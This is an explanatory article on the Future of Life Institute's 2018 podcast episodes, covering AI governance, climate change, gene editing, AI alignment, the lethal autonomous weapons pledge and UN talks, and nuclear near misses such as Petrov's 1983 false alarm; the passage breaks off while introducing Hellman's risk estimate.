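# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2018: autonomous weapons, nuclear risk and existential hope

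## The two podcasts and their 2018 programme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. Under its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, it funds research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, runs workshops, and campaigns on weapons. In 2018 it produced two interview podcasts. Ariel Conn hosted the older one, the FLI Podcast, and Lucas Perry started the AI Alignment Podcast in April.

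Both hosts came from outside broadcasting. Conn, a former seismologist, oversaw FLI's communications and digital media. Perry had worked with the mayor and council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to divest the city from companies that make nuclear weapons. The two had already recorded an episode together, FLI's *A conversation with Lucas Perry about nuclear risk* (2016), about deterrence and how individuals could lower the risk of war.

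Conn had released an episode on or near the last business day of every month since July 2016. The *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) listed four subject areas for the show: AI and autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, biotechnology, and climate change. Conn usually interviewed two guests together, and FLI published transcripts. The March episode, *Navigating AI Safety* (FLI, 2018), ran for 58 minutes.

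### Thirteen episodes

| Date (2018) | Guests | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Richard Mallah, Chelsea Finn | What did AI researchers achieve in 2017, and where did they struggle? |
| 28 February | Meia Chita-Tegmark, Lucas Perry | How can AI share human values if people disagree about them? |
| 30 March | Victoria Krakovna, Shahar Avin | How can society prevent both malicious use of AI and accidents? |
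| 27 April | Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville | What are the odds of nuclear war this century? |
| 31 May | Melissa Hanham, Dave Schmerler | How did the nuclear disputes with North Korea and Iran get so tense? |
| 28 June | Charlie Oliver, Randi Williams | How can ordinary citizens join the discussion of AI? |
| 31 July | Paul Scharre, Toby Walsh, Richard Moyes and three others | Why do AI researchers fear "killer robots", and why can't countries agree on them? |
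| August | Allan Dafoe, Jessica Cussins | How can governments prepare for AI? |
| 27 September | Paul Scharre, Mike Horowitz | Will officers trust AI too much in nuclear warning systems? |
| 11 October (special) | Martin Rees | How can humanity survive the next century? |
| 31 October | Alexander Verbeek, John Moorhead | Can the world avoid the worst of climate change? |
| 30 November | Catherine Rhodes | Who should govern risky biology, and how? |
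| 21 December | A year-end panel | What future should people hope for? |

Nine of the thirteen episodes had the usual two guests, and November's would have been the tenth if Rhodes's fellow guest had not fallen ill. Of the four subject areas, AI was the main topic of six episodes, nuclear weapons of three, and climate change and biotechnology of one each. The other two episodes were FLI's *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018), in which the Cambridge cosmologist discussed his new book, and *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, on the chance of something extremely good happening to humanity.

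Two of the episodes accompanied FLI projects. FLI's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) came out thirteen days after FLI launched its pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a person making that decision. FLI's *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) came out in September, the same month FLI gave an award to the family of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who distrusted a false missile alarm in 1983.

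The May episode, FLI's *Nuclear Dilemmas, From North Korea to Iran* (2018), was the most topical of the three on nuclear weapons. The United States had just left the agreement under which Iran froze its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and President Trump's planned summit with North Korea had been cancelled, then possibly revived. Hanham and Schmerler, of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies at the Middlebury Institute, explained how they track weapons programmes using public information. Their first sign of a North Korean nuclear test is often an automatic earthquake alert near the village of Punggye-ri, where natural earthquakes are rare. A test is shallow, tends to happen on the hour or half hour, and leaves a seismic trace unlike an earthquake's. Aircraft and ground stations then monitor for isotopes of xenon, a gas that can leak from the tunnel. The isotopes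 decay quickly, so analysts sometimes learn only that the explosion was nuclear, and sometimes detect nothing.

Hanham thought that the United States had made an agreement with North Korea less likely by leaving the one with Iran, because other states need to know that later presidents will keep an American promise. She also warned that North Korea was "not agreeing to give up nuclear weapons anytime soon", whether or not the summit took place. North Korea kept its weapons after the summit went ahead.

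### Governing AI: Dafoe and Cussins

Allan Dafoe directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jessica Cussins was an AI policy specialist at FLI. Their conversation, FLI's *Artificial Intelligence*, began with Dafoe's claim that AI "will transform the nature of wealth and power". He gave several reasons. Like electricity or the railway, AI can change many industries at once and prompt further inventions in each. Like the printing press, it can change how states, armies and firms organise themselves. But AI also does some of the thinking, and people increasingly think for a living, so it can replace workers as well as help them.

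Dafoe also argued that once a firm has built a good AI service, serving another customer costs it almost nothing. The main cost is the fixed cost of building the system, so firms compete to build the best one, and whichever succeeds can take most of the world market. He counted three AI giants in China and a handful in the United States, and said Europe was worried about having none.

Dafoe used the economic idea of an externality, a good or bad effect that a transaction has on people outside it, to explain who should regulate AI. If the effects of an AI system stay within a town, the town should regulate it, because different towns will try different rules and everyone can learn from the results. If the effects cross borders, governments have to negotiate. That is harder, and mistakes are more serious because nobody is trying different rules for comparison. Dafoe thought most of AI's externalities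 were international.

When Conn asked how a bureaucracy could keep up with such a fast-moving technology, Cussins objected to the idea that research races ahead while policy trails behind. She said researchers and their employers already make political and ethical choices when they design a system, so policy can start there. Dafoe agreed, and both thought public trust was a practical necessity. Cussins pointed to Google, which had said it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the US military after employees protested. She preferred the way France had written its national strategy, through a year of consultation and hundreds of interviews, to the American emphasis on defence and removing regulatory barriers.

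Dafoe's central claim was about the AI race. Researchers, companies and countries that believe they will lose something by falling behind have a reason to sacrifice things such as privacy or safety testing for speed. A self-driving car rushed to market may kill people in separate accidents, but if hackers can take over every car of that model at once, the cars become closer to a weapon of mass destruction. Dafoe said that everyone might do better by slowing down, but that while they see a prize they will probably go faster than is good for any of them. He called this the global issue of the era.

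The argument depends only on the belief that there is a prize, so it holds even if the winner gains little. But it weakens the case for Dafoe's own first remedy, a strong norm that the companies profiting most from AI should set an example, as he praised Alphabet, Google's parent, for doing. If competition makes firms give up whatever slows them down, they are likely to give up voluntary good conduct. Cussins's call for outside checks by governments, academics and campaigners is more consistent with the argument, although the international efforts she could cite in 2018 were mostly statements of intent, such as the G7's Charlevoix vision for AI.

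Governments have since passed binding laws, and FLI's September 2026 newsletter reported that the European Union was enforcing its AI Act. But the race has continued, and FLI's August 2026 newsletter reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down.

### Climate change: Verbeek and Moorhead

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published a report comparing the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. Conn built FLI's *Can We Avoid the Worst of Climate Change?* (2018) around that report. Her guests were Alexander Verbeek, a Dutch diplomat who had founded an annual meeting on climate and security, and John Moorhead, who ran Drawdown Switzerland. Moorhead's organisation promotes the work of Project Drawdown, a catalogue of 80 existing ways to cut greenhouse gas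 emissions or remove the gases from the air.

Verbeek's main claim, made early on, was that the world could still keep warming below 1.5°C, but only if it cut carbon emissions by 45% within twelve years. Much of the hour was about why half a degree mattered. Moorhead said that fresh water in the Mediterranean region would fall by 9% at 1.5°C and 17% at 2°C, and that seas would rise by 40 and 50 centimetres respectively. Verbeek said the extra ten centimetres would force ten million more people to move. He added that 70 to 90% of coral reefs would die at 1.5°C, and that hardly any would survive at 2°C.

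Moorhead also explained why scientists feared crossing 2°C of warming. Ice reflects sunlight, and the darker land or water under it absorbs heat, so melting causes more warming and more melting. Thawing permafrost releases methane, a strong greenhouse gas, which causes more warming and more thawing. Past a point he placed at around 2°C, these processes could sustain warming by themselves. Even if countries kept all their Paris Agreement pledges, warming would reach about 3°C.

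The guests disagreed about solutions. Verbeek thought the IPCC relied too heavily on technologies that nobody had proved at scale. Moorhead replied that the IPCC's measures and Drawdown's largely overlapped, but he shared the concern about growing crops for energy and capturing the carbon dioxide, because politicians might delay action while they waited for it and the crops would compete with food for land. On economic growth, Verbeek argued that an economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every twenty years (actually closer to 24), and that a planet of fixed size cannot sustain that for ever. Moorhead wanted a different kind of growth rather than less of it. He cited Drawdown's estimate that its measures would cost a net $29.6 trillion over thirty years and save $74.4 trillion.

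Conn was the gloomiest of the three. She had started Drawdown's book full of hope, but lost some of it as she saw how many technologies the world would have to adopt. She held on to the idea that enough people changing their own lives would push governments to act. Moorhead encouraged her with a list of some thirty measures that could begin at once and would deliver about 40% of the total reduction. But his list included mass transit, cycle lanes, walkable cities and a good deal of farming, none of which a household can do alone. The 40% therefore reflects what cities and farmers could do more than the changes to diets and flights that the three went on to discuss.

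Global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising, apart from a dip during the pandemic in 2020, and 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

### Biotechnology: Rhodes and the gene-edited twins

Conn had already planned a biotechnology episode for November when news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have made the first gene-edited babies. He had used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at chosen points, on human embryos to make them resistant to HIV. According to the Carnegie Council's *Gene Editing Governance & Dr. He Jiankui, with Jeffrey Kahn* (2019), the woman who carried the embryos gave birth to twins in October 2018.

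Catherine Rhodes, deputy director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had spent years on an older problem, the governance of biotechnology. She began with it in FLI's *Governing Biotechnology, From Avian Flu to Genetically-Modified Babies with Catherine Rhodes* (2018). Some years earlier, researchers had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed between ferrets, which laboratories use as a model for transmission between people. The work might help doctors prepare for a pandemic, or help someone make a weapon. An American advisory board on biosecurity recommended against publishing the papers in full. This shocked the researchers, because they had received approval for the experiments.

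Rhodes took this to show that publication is too late to intervene, because by then the scientists' careers depend on the paper and a manuscript submitted online may already be out of anyone's control. Funders and institutions should raise the question of misuse while a project is still being designed, and scientists need enough training to answer it. Even then, a careful scientist can miss the danger, because somebody could make a weapon by combining one laboratory's study of a germ with an unrelated laboratory's better way of dispersing particles. Rhodes concluded that scientists could not carry the responsibility alone. Policymakers have to tell them which threats are serious, and the public should have a say in which risks are worth taking.

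She was less hopeful about agreement between countries. A government that regulates a technology lightly may gain an economic advantage, so each has a reason to avoid strict rules, and slowing down a profitable technology is "a difficult sell". Disagreement about ethics also makes agreement harder. The United Nations had adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning because member states could not agree on the moral status of the embryo.

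The bird flu researchers had worked openly and with permission, whereas He Jiankui appeared to have hidden his work on the twins from his university, his funders and his government. Rhodes found it worrying that so many safeguards could fail together, but took some comfort from how quickly other scientists condemned He's work. Their reaction may well have deterred imitators, but it came after the births, which was too late by Rhodes's own reasoning about checks at the publication stage.

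She said she did not know whether China would tighten its rules. China has since done so. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and Chinese criminal law has banned implanting gene-edited embryos since 2021. The law bans one use of gene editing but leaves the technique itself legal, an approach that the bioethicist Alta Charo described as typical of the field in a Microsoft Research podcast (2025).

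### Perry's series, and what became of the shows

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Conn had given it one episode, FLI's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), recorded before Perry became her fellow host. A general monthly show probably could not have done much more, because the problem includes working out how a machine could learn what people value, as well as deciding whose values count and whether any of them are correct. Perry's series covered only this problem and moved between technical research and moral philosophy. He introduced it in FLI's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), promising guests from fields including machine learning, governance, ethics and psychology. New episodes were due on the 15th of the month or the following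 Monday, about halfway between Conn's.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of that first conversation, is a method by which a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour. This is difficult because people make mistakes, which the program has to distinguish from preferences. Perry returned to the method in December in FLI's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), the seventh episode of the series.

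In July he spoke with Roman Yampolskiy about cybersecurity and its place in AI safety. The next three episodes in FLI's podcast archive were philosophical. One was about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, and another was about moral uncertainty, or how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. In October the philosopher Peter Singer discussed moral realism, the view that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks. These questions matter in practice to people building AI, because if moral facts exist, a capable system might discover some that its makers had missed. Otherwise it would have only conflicting human preferences to guide it.

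The AI Alignment Podcast ended in 2020 after 29 episodes, by FLI's count. Conn returned to climate change in autumn 2019 with a separate series, Not Cool, interviewing more than 30 experts in three months. FLI does not appear to have published audience figures for either of the 2018 shows. Kumar (2020), in *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, named the most popular episodes of 2019 but gave no numbers.

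Perry later also hosted the main FLI Podcast, where his guests included a biological weapons specialist who discussed the lessons of COVID-19. Gus Docker now hosts it, and episodes come out weekly. The twelve most recent episodes on the podcast's site in mid-2026 were all about AI, covering subjects from companion chatbots to a global ban on superintelligence.

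## Autonomous weapons: the pledge and the argument over a ban

Max Tegmark announced the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) on 18 July 2018 in Stockholm, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which draws more than 5,000 researchers a year. Signatories agree that the decision to take a life "should never be delegated to a machine". They ask governments for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and promise, until such laws exist, to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. The pledge's moral argument is that machines would kill people without anyone clearly being to blame. It also makes a practical argument, that the weapons would make killing easy and hard to trace, and that a single group could start an arms race by building them. The pledge has no penalties, and nobody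 checks whether signatories keep it.

Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories at the launch. They included Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. By the time Conn recorded her July episode, more than 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed. The pledge had 5,218 signatures in August 2026, so more than half came in the first two weeks.

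In an earlier open letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The pledge asked researchers and companies to commit themselves, although few of them were giving anything up. Anthony Aguirre, another FLI founder, said on the podcast's year-end episode that he didn't think the signatories had been planning to build such weapons. He said the pledge was meant to create a norm, like the one that makes biotechnology companies want nothing to do with biological weapons. He accepted that some companies would arm the military, but he was uneasy about the same companies also holding everyone's data, and he thought regulation was probably necessary too.

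There was already some evidence that a norm could work. Meyer (2018) reports in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that dozens of experts had boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, earlier that year over its reported work with a defence firm on AI-based missiles. KAIST denied working on killer robots and promised to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

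On the Future of Life Institute's July episode, Conn said that she personally supported a ban, and she ended by asking listeners to sign the pledge. Five of her six guests were also campaigning for new international limits. The sixth, Paul Scharre, doubted that a ban would work, but she interviewed him first and for more than half an hour. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He returned in September to discuss machines in nuclear forces.

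### Where to draw the line

Scharre called a weapon autonomous if it could search for a target, identify it, decide to attack and carry out the attack by itself, however intelligent it was. The homing torpedoes that Germany built in the Second World War don't meet this definition, because a submarine crew found the ship before firing at it. The Israeli Harpy drone is autonomous because it searches for radar signals and attacks their source without human approval. As far as Scharre knew, nobody had used the Harpy this way in combat.

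FLI's definition covered only weapons that kill people, so a drone that hunts radars arguably fell outside it. The British government had described an autonomous weapon as one that understands its commander's intent. Richard Moyes, who ran the campaign group Article 36, thought this definition was close to science fiction and had kept Britain out of the useful part of the debate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch was less worried about definitions, since negotiators usually settle the wording last. Scharre had seen diplomats argue heatedly at the UN while picturing different machines.

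Moyes's group had proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" to move the discussion from the machine to the person. He said that nobody was suggesting weapons with no human control, but that a person who presses a button because of a prompt on a screen, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

Scharre gave an example of how hard it is to turn this into a rule for engineers. A soldier sees a tank and launches a missile that finds it by radar. If the missile can search one kilometre for one minute, the soldier has in effect chosen the target. If it can search 1,000 kilometres for eight hours, the soldier has chosen only a region and a type of object. Both missiles might use the same sensor and software. Scharre compared the first to a police dog sent after a suspect and the second to a mad dog roaming the streets.

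Moyes drew the line using the same two quantities, area and time. Armies already use weapons that search for the heat shape of an armoured vehicle, and he thought people accepted this because the area is small and the strike comes soon after launch. As the area and time grow, the commander knows less about what the weapon will encounter. He also argued from the laws of war, which give a commander duties to fulfil for each attack. If a single "attack" can last all day and cover a province, the commander fulfils those duties only once for many separate uses of force, so the duties lose much of their meaning.

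Neither man proposed a numerical limit. Scharre said that the right limit for tanks in a city would be wrong for ships on the high seas, and he saw this as a reason to doubt that a ban would hold. Moyes was defending a principle, so he could leave the numbers to negotiators.

### The case for a ban

Docherty wanted a ban on developing, making and using the weapons before any army had them, because governments find it hard to give up a weapon they own. Rules about when to use the weapons would depend on everyone obeying them, and she expected dictators to get the weapons and ignore the rules. A ban would also create a stigma, which can restrain even countries that don't sign.

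Scharre later gave an example that supports her view, in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). Countries could lawfully lay landmines if they marked and recorded the minefields, but many scattered mines from the air instead. A global movement concluded that only a complete ban would protect civilians. Scharre called the same reasoning about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible", though he did not adopt it himself.

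Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who helped organise the pledge, said that people wrongly reduced several dangers to one. His main fear for the next ten years or so was that armies would trust "stupid AI" that could not tell a fighter from a civilian or judge whether an attack was proportionate. He thought the competent machines that came later would be worse in other ways. They would be cheap enough for small states and terrorists, bad actors would remove any ethical safeguards, and no one could tell from a captured drone who had sent it.

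As AI improves, the first of these dangers shrinks and the second grows, so the first supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban. Walsh thought machines as intelligent as people were 50 or 100 years away. Progress since then makes that estimate look much too long, so his later worries deserve more weight now than he gave them.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, had an objection that better technology would not remove. He argued that killing is wrong unless the killer has reasons that justify it. A computer applies a rule when certain conditions are met, but it has no reasons and no grasp of what a life is worth. Any killing it does is therefore arbitrary, even if a soldier would have shot the same person. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took a similar view, calling this a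 moral line that better technology could not move.

The obvious objection is that a torpedo has no reasons either, and people judge the crew's reasons instead. Asaro denied that programming a machine in advance amounts to human control. He seems right about a weapon that roams for hours, but much less so about one launched at a tank its operator can see. His argument is therefore strongest against the weapons that Moyes and Scharre had already singled out by area and time.

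Asaro also described an accountability gap. To convict a commander of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove intent. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a village, suspecting that it will massacre people, can later say that nobody meant it to. This would make war crimes easier to commit and harder to punish. Lawsuits wouldn't fill the gap, because victims generally cannot sue an invading army. Arms makers therefore lack the fear of being sued that makes carmakers careful. This problem looks easier to fix than the moral one. He mentioned that the owner of an escaped tiger is liable for the harm it does, whatever the owner intended, and states could write a similar rule for commanders.

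### Scharre's doubts

Scharre thought that people on both sides were conflating whether autonomous weapons would be bad with whether a ban could work. Campaigners tended to believe that the weapons would be terrible and that countries could ban them. Their opponents tended to believe that the weapons would make war more humane and that bans don't work. Scharre himself doubted that weapons without human control over targeting would improve war, but he also doubted that countries would agree to give them up.

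For his book *Army of None*, he had listed attempts to restrict weapons going back to ancient India and looked for what the successful ones had in common. He put clarity first. In the Second World War, the European powers held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. They also tried at first not to bomb cities, and Hitler, fearing retaliation, ordered the Luftwaffe to hit only military targets in Britain. Then a German bomber went off course at night and hit central London by mistake, Churchill had Berlin bombed in return, and Hitler announced the Blitz. The rule against gas was simple, while the rule that allowed bombing only military targets collapsed after a navigation error. A limit on autonomous weapons expressed in minutes and kilometres looks much more like the bombing rule.

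He also thought that countries weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical ones, but most countries gave up only the chemical ones, because they saw less military value in them. Agreement is also easier when few countries have the technology. Walsh's prediction that autonomous weapons would be cheap and widely available is one of the main arguments for a ban, but if he was right, a ban would also be harder to achieve, because a great many governments and armed groups would have to hold back.

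These conditions also weaken Docherty's favourite precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Countries agreed to it before armies had used such lasers widely, which shows that a ban can come early. But lasers designed to blind people are easy to define, and armies could do without them.

Scharre also had doubts about the method. Campaigners won the bans on landmines and cluster munitions by pointing to people whom those weapons were maiming every day, but autonomous weapons had no such victims yet. While he waited to discuss the pledge on CNN, somebody in the break room asked him what it was about, and he said some AI scientists had promised not to build killer robots. He thought it sounded like science fiction to most people. Most earlier bans had come from great powers worried about losing an advantage, and he didn't think those powers would be persuaded by hearing that their weapons would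 break humanitarian law. When Conn raised this with Docherty, she replied that a treaty can have both humanitarian and security motives, and that the ban on chemical weapons was partly about security.

Militaries have their own reasons to avoid using autonomous weapons. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew over the horizon and searched for a Soviet ship. The Navy never used it in combat. Officers didn't trust it to pick the right ship, and a missile that found nothing was an expensive waste. Scharre guessed that the Navy retired it for these reasons. He expected the worry about waste to fade once drones could fly home. Cheap drones have since also reduced that worry, because losing one matters little.

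### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. By July 2018 they had held five meetings of up to a week each. Twenty-six countries supported a ban, while Israel, Russia and the United States said it was too early to decide where the talks should lead. Campaigners listed China with an asterisk because it wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development or production.

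Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Conn that governments could negotiate the treaty in 2019 if they agreed on a mandate to do so by the end of 2018. Building support for a treaty was slower than negotiating one would be.

They didn't agree on a mandate. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. This was close to what Scharre had recommended on the podcast, which was to work out what role people should play in decisions to kill before deciding what kind of document to write. The group produced a draft, and 42 countries were ready to negotiate from it in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text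 defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They had still not decided whether the instrument would be binding.

The question of a ban came back at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Fifty states had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States suggested spending five years on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026) traces the last night's drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text still had states negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected,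 and by half past three both the prohibitions and the word "negotiate" had gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding. They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tegmark complained that they had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

Nobody has tested Wareham's estimate, because the mandate it depended on never came. Her estimate was not unusual. The ICRC also called for binding rules within a year, and the 25 days proposed for 2027 are about as much time as all the talks she had counted by 2018. She was right that getting countries to start would be the slow part, but she treated starting and negotiating as separate problems, and in Geneva they were the same problem. Delegates arguing over the mandate were already arguing over whether a treaty should add new prohibitions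 or restate existing law. Because decisions there required consensus, any country that could block the start of negotiations could also block a final treaty.

A year is more realistic among countries that already agree. When the CCW failed to ban landmines, willing governments negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside it in about fourteen months, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar group of governments exists for autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and 163 states supported its 2026 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions don't bind anyone, and a treaty without the main military powers would have to rely on the stigma that Docherty described.

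Scharre's prediction that humanitarian pressure would not move the major powers has held up so far, but it is harder to say whether he was right about the reason. NPR reported that semi-autonomous drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that drones of all kinds had caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, by the UN's count. People still controlled these weapons remotely. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places, but not widely. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, used "autonomous weapons" more loosely and described their growing deployment in several wars. Drones now have many victims, but most were killed by weapons that a ban on full autonomy would still allow.

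### Google, and the great powers

The pledge's supporters could point to one large success in 2018, Google's decision to let its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon lapse. The project used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Asaro saw it as the first step towards drones that choose their own targets, because anyone building them would have to automate image analysis first. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and almost 1,200 academics signed another that Asaro helped to organise. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Asaro's account suggests that the protest worked because the Pentagon could not match technology companies' salaries and so needed their researchers, who could refuse to take part.

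In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, co-wrote the announcement. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Google and Musk's xAI. None of this breaks the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, not other military work. But Aguirre had said the pledge was meant to create a norm that would keep technology companies visibly apart from weapons, and by that standard it has failed with two of its best-known signatories.

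Scharre had expected limits to come from great powers, and had said that a legally binding text mattered less than people assumed. A hint of this came in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Even if both countries keep to it, being involved is a lower standard than the one Moyes proposed, because someone who simply follows an on-screen instruction to press a button is also involved.

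## Nuclear war: Petrov, the odds and the role of machines

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when a red screen flashed "missile launch". A satellite had picked up flashes of light, and a computer had classified them as five American missiles. Petrov had minutes to decide what to report. The satellite seemed to be working, so procedure required him to report an attack. He told his commanders it was a false alarm, although he could not yet confirm that.

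Petrov considered things that the computer had no data on. The satellite system was brand new, and he knew it might have faults. He also reasoned that an American surprise attack would have to be overwhelming, because anything less would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back, and five missiles were far too few. But the political situation made an attack more plausible. Earlier that month Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people. Paul Scharre, discussing the case on the Future of Life Institute's September episode, said that Petrov had put the odds at about 50/50 and followed his gut feeling. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had caused the false alarm.

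### The Future of Life Award

On the 35th anniversary of the alarm, FLI gave Petrov's family $50,000 at the Museum of Mathematics in New York as part of the Future of Life Award, which it had created for people who take exceptional measures to protect humanity's future. Petrov had died in 2017, so his daughter Elena collected the award. She had learned what he did only in 1998, when a German journalist contacted the family. Her brother Dmitry did not reach New York. In the headline of *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*, Tegmark (2018) writes that the United States denied him a visa, but in the text he explains that the embassy delayed it and Dmitry missed his flight. Tegmark told the audience that the episode showed how frosty relations with Russia had become, which made an accidental war more likely.

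People drew different lessons from Petrov's story. Beatrice Fihn, who had helped bring about the new UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, said the world could not keep relying on luck and heroes. The mathematician Hannah Fry said it was sometimes crucial to keep a person in the loop as algorithms take over decisions. Fihn's lesson seems stronger, because if Petrov really thought the odds were even, another competent officer could easily have reported an attack.

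The first award, in 2017, went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer. *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored* (Davey, 2017) gives FLI's account of what he did. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days, the temperature on board had passed 45°C, and they thought a war might have started. The captain decided to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and Arkhipov refused. FLI gave his daughter and grandson $50,000 at a ceremony in London.

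Historians disagree about how much of this happened. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites an interview with the submarine's communications officer. He said that Arkhipov did help to calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo on purpose. Sources also conflict on whether the officers could have fired it without orders from Moscow.

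### Sixty incidents and no number

Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville, both of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, discussed their report with Conn in the Future of Life Institute's *What Are the Odds of Nuclear War?* (2018). They had collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and sorted them into 14 scenarios.

Six of the scenarios begin with a government that knows it is not under nuclear attack but feels threatened enough to strike first. The threat may come from a war it is fighting, a war between its allies and those of another country, or a crisis without fighting, and in each case the escalation may be deliberate or unintended. In the other eight, a government wrongly believes that another country has attacked it and launches a strike in retaliation. Four of these start with a nuclear explosion that no government meant as an act of war, such as an accident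 or a terrorist bomb, and four start with a false alarm.

Some of the incidents are strange. In 1960 a new American radar system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack, with "99.9 percent certainty". Officers doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was visiting New York, reasoning much like Petrov's. During the Cuban crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm in Minnesota. The wrong alarm then sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear bombers headed for the runway. The case that most surprised de Neufville began with Israel's mistaken attack on an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967. The US Navy had no conventionally armed planes ready, so it sent planes carrying nuclear weapons to help. The Secretary of Defense recalled them within minutes.

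Conn said it was "a bummer" to read the report and not find a probability. Baum and de Neufville had several reasons for not giving one. The only nuclear war was in 1945. One war in 72 years gives a risk of 1 in 72 a year, but only the United States had the bomb in 1945, so nobody could retaliate. Near misses provide more data, but only if it's possible to judge how near each one was, and experts disagree about whether luck or reliable safeguards prevented war. The list of near misses is also incomplete, because the researchers searched only in English and because China and Russia disclose much less than the United States. Finally, Baum and colleagues point out that a large enough nuclear war would have left few people to study the record, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

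De Neufville also warned that people like to say the world came close to nuclear war when it didn't. He thought a number of the incidents had been "blown a little bit out of proportion", and that in many of them somebody caught the error quickly. Baum took some hope from finding that events he had worried about had come less close to war than he had believed. Accounts of Petrov's alarm also differ. Their report describes a single missile that he declined to report, whereas FLI describes five missiles and says he reported a false alarm. Petrov deserved a prize on either account, but neither he nor Arkhipov could have started a nuclear war alone, so their stories are poor evidence of how likely one was.

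### Hellman's four steps

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had given a numerical estimate of the risk ten years earlier. He considered only one route to nuclear war, a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis, and divided it into four steps. His course handout, Hellman (2012), *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains where the inputs to his estimate came from.

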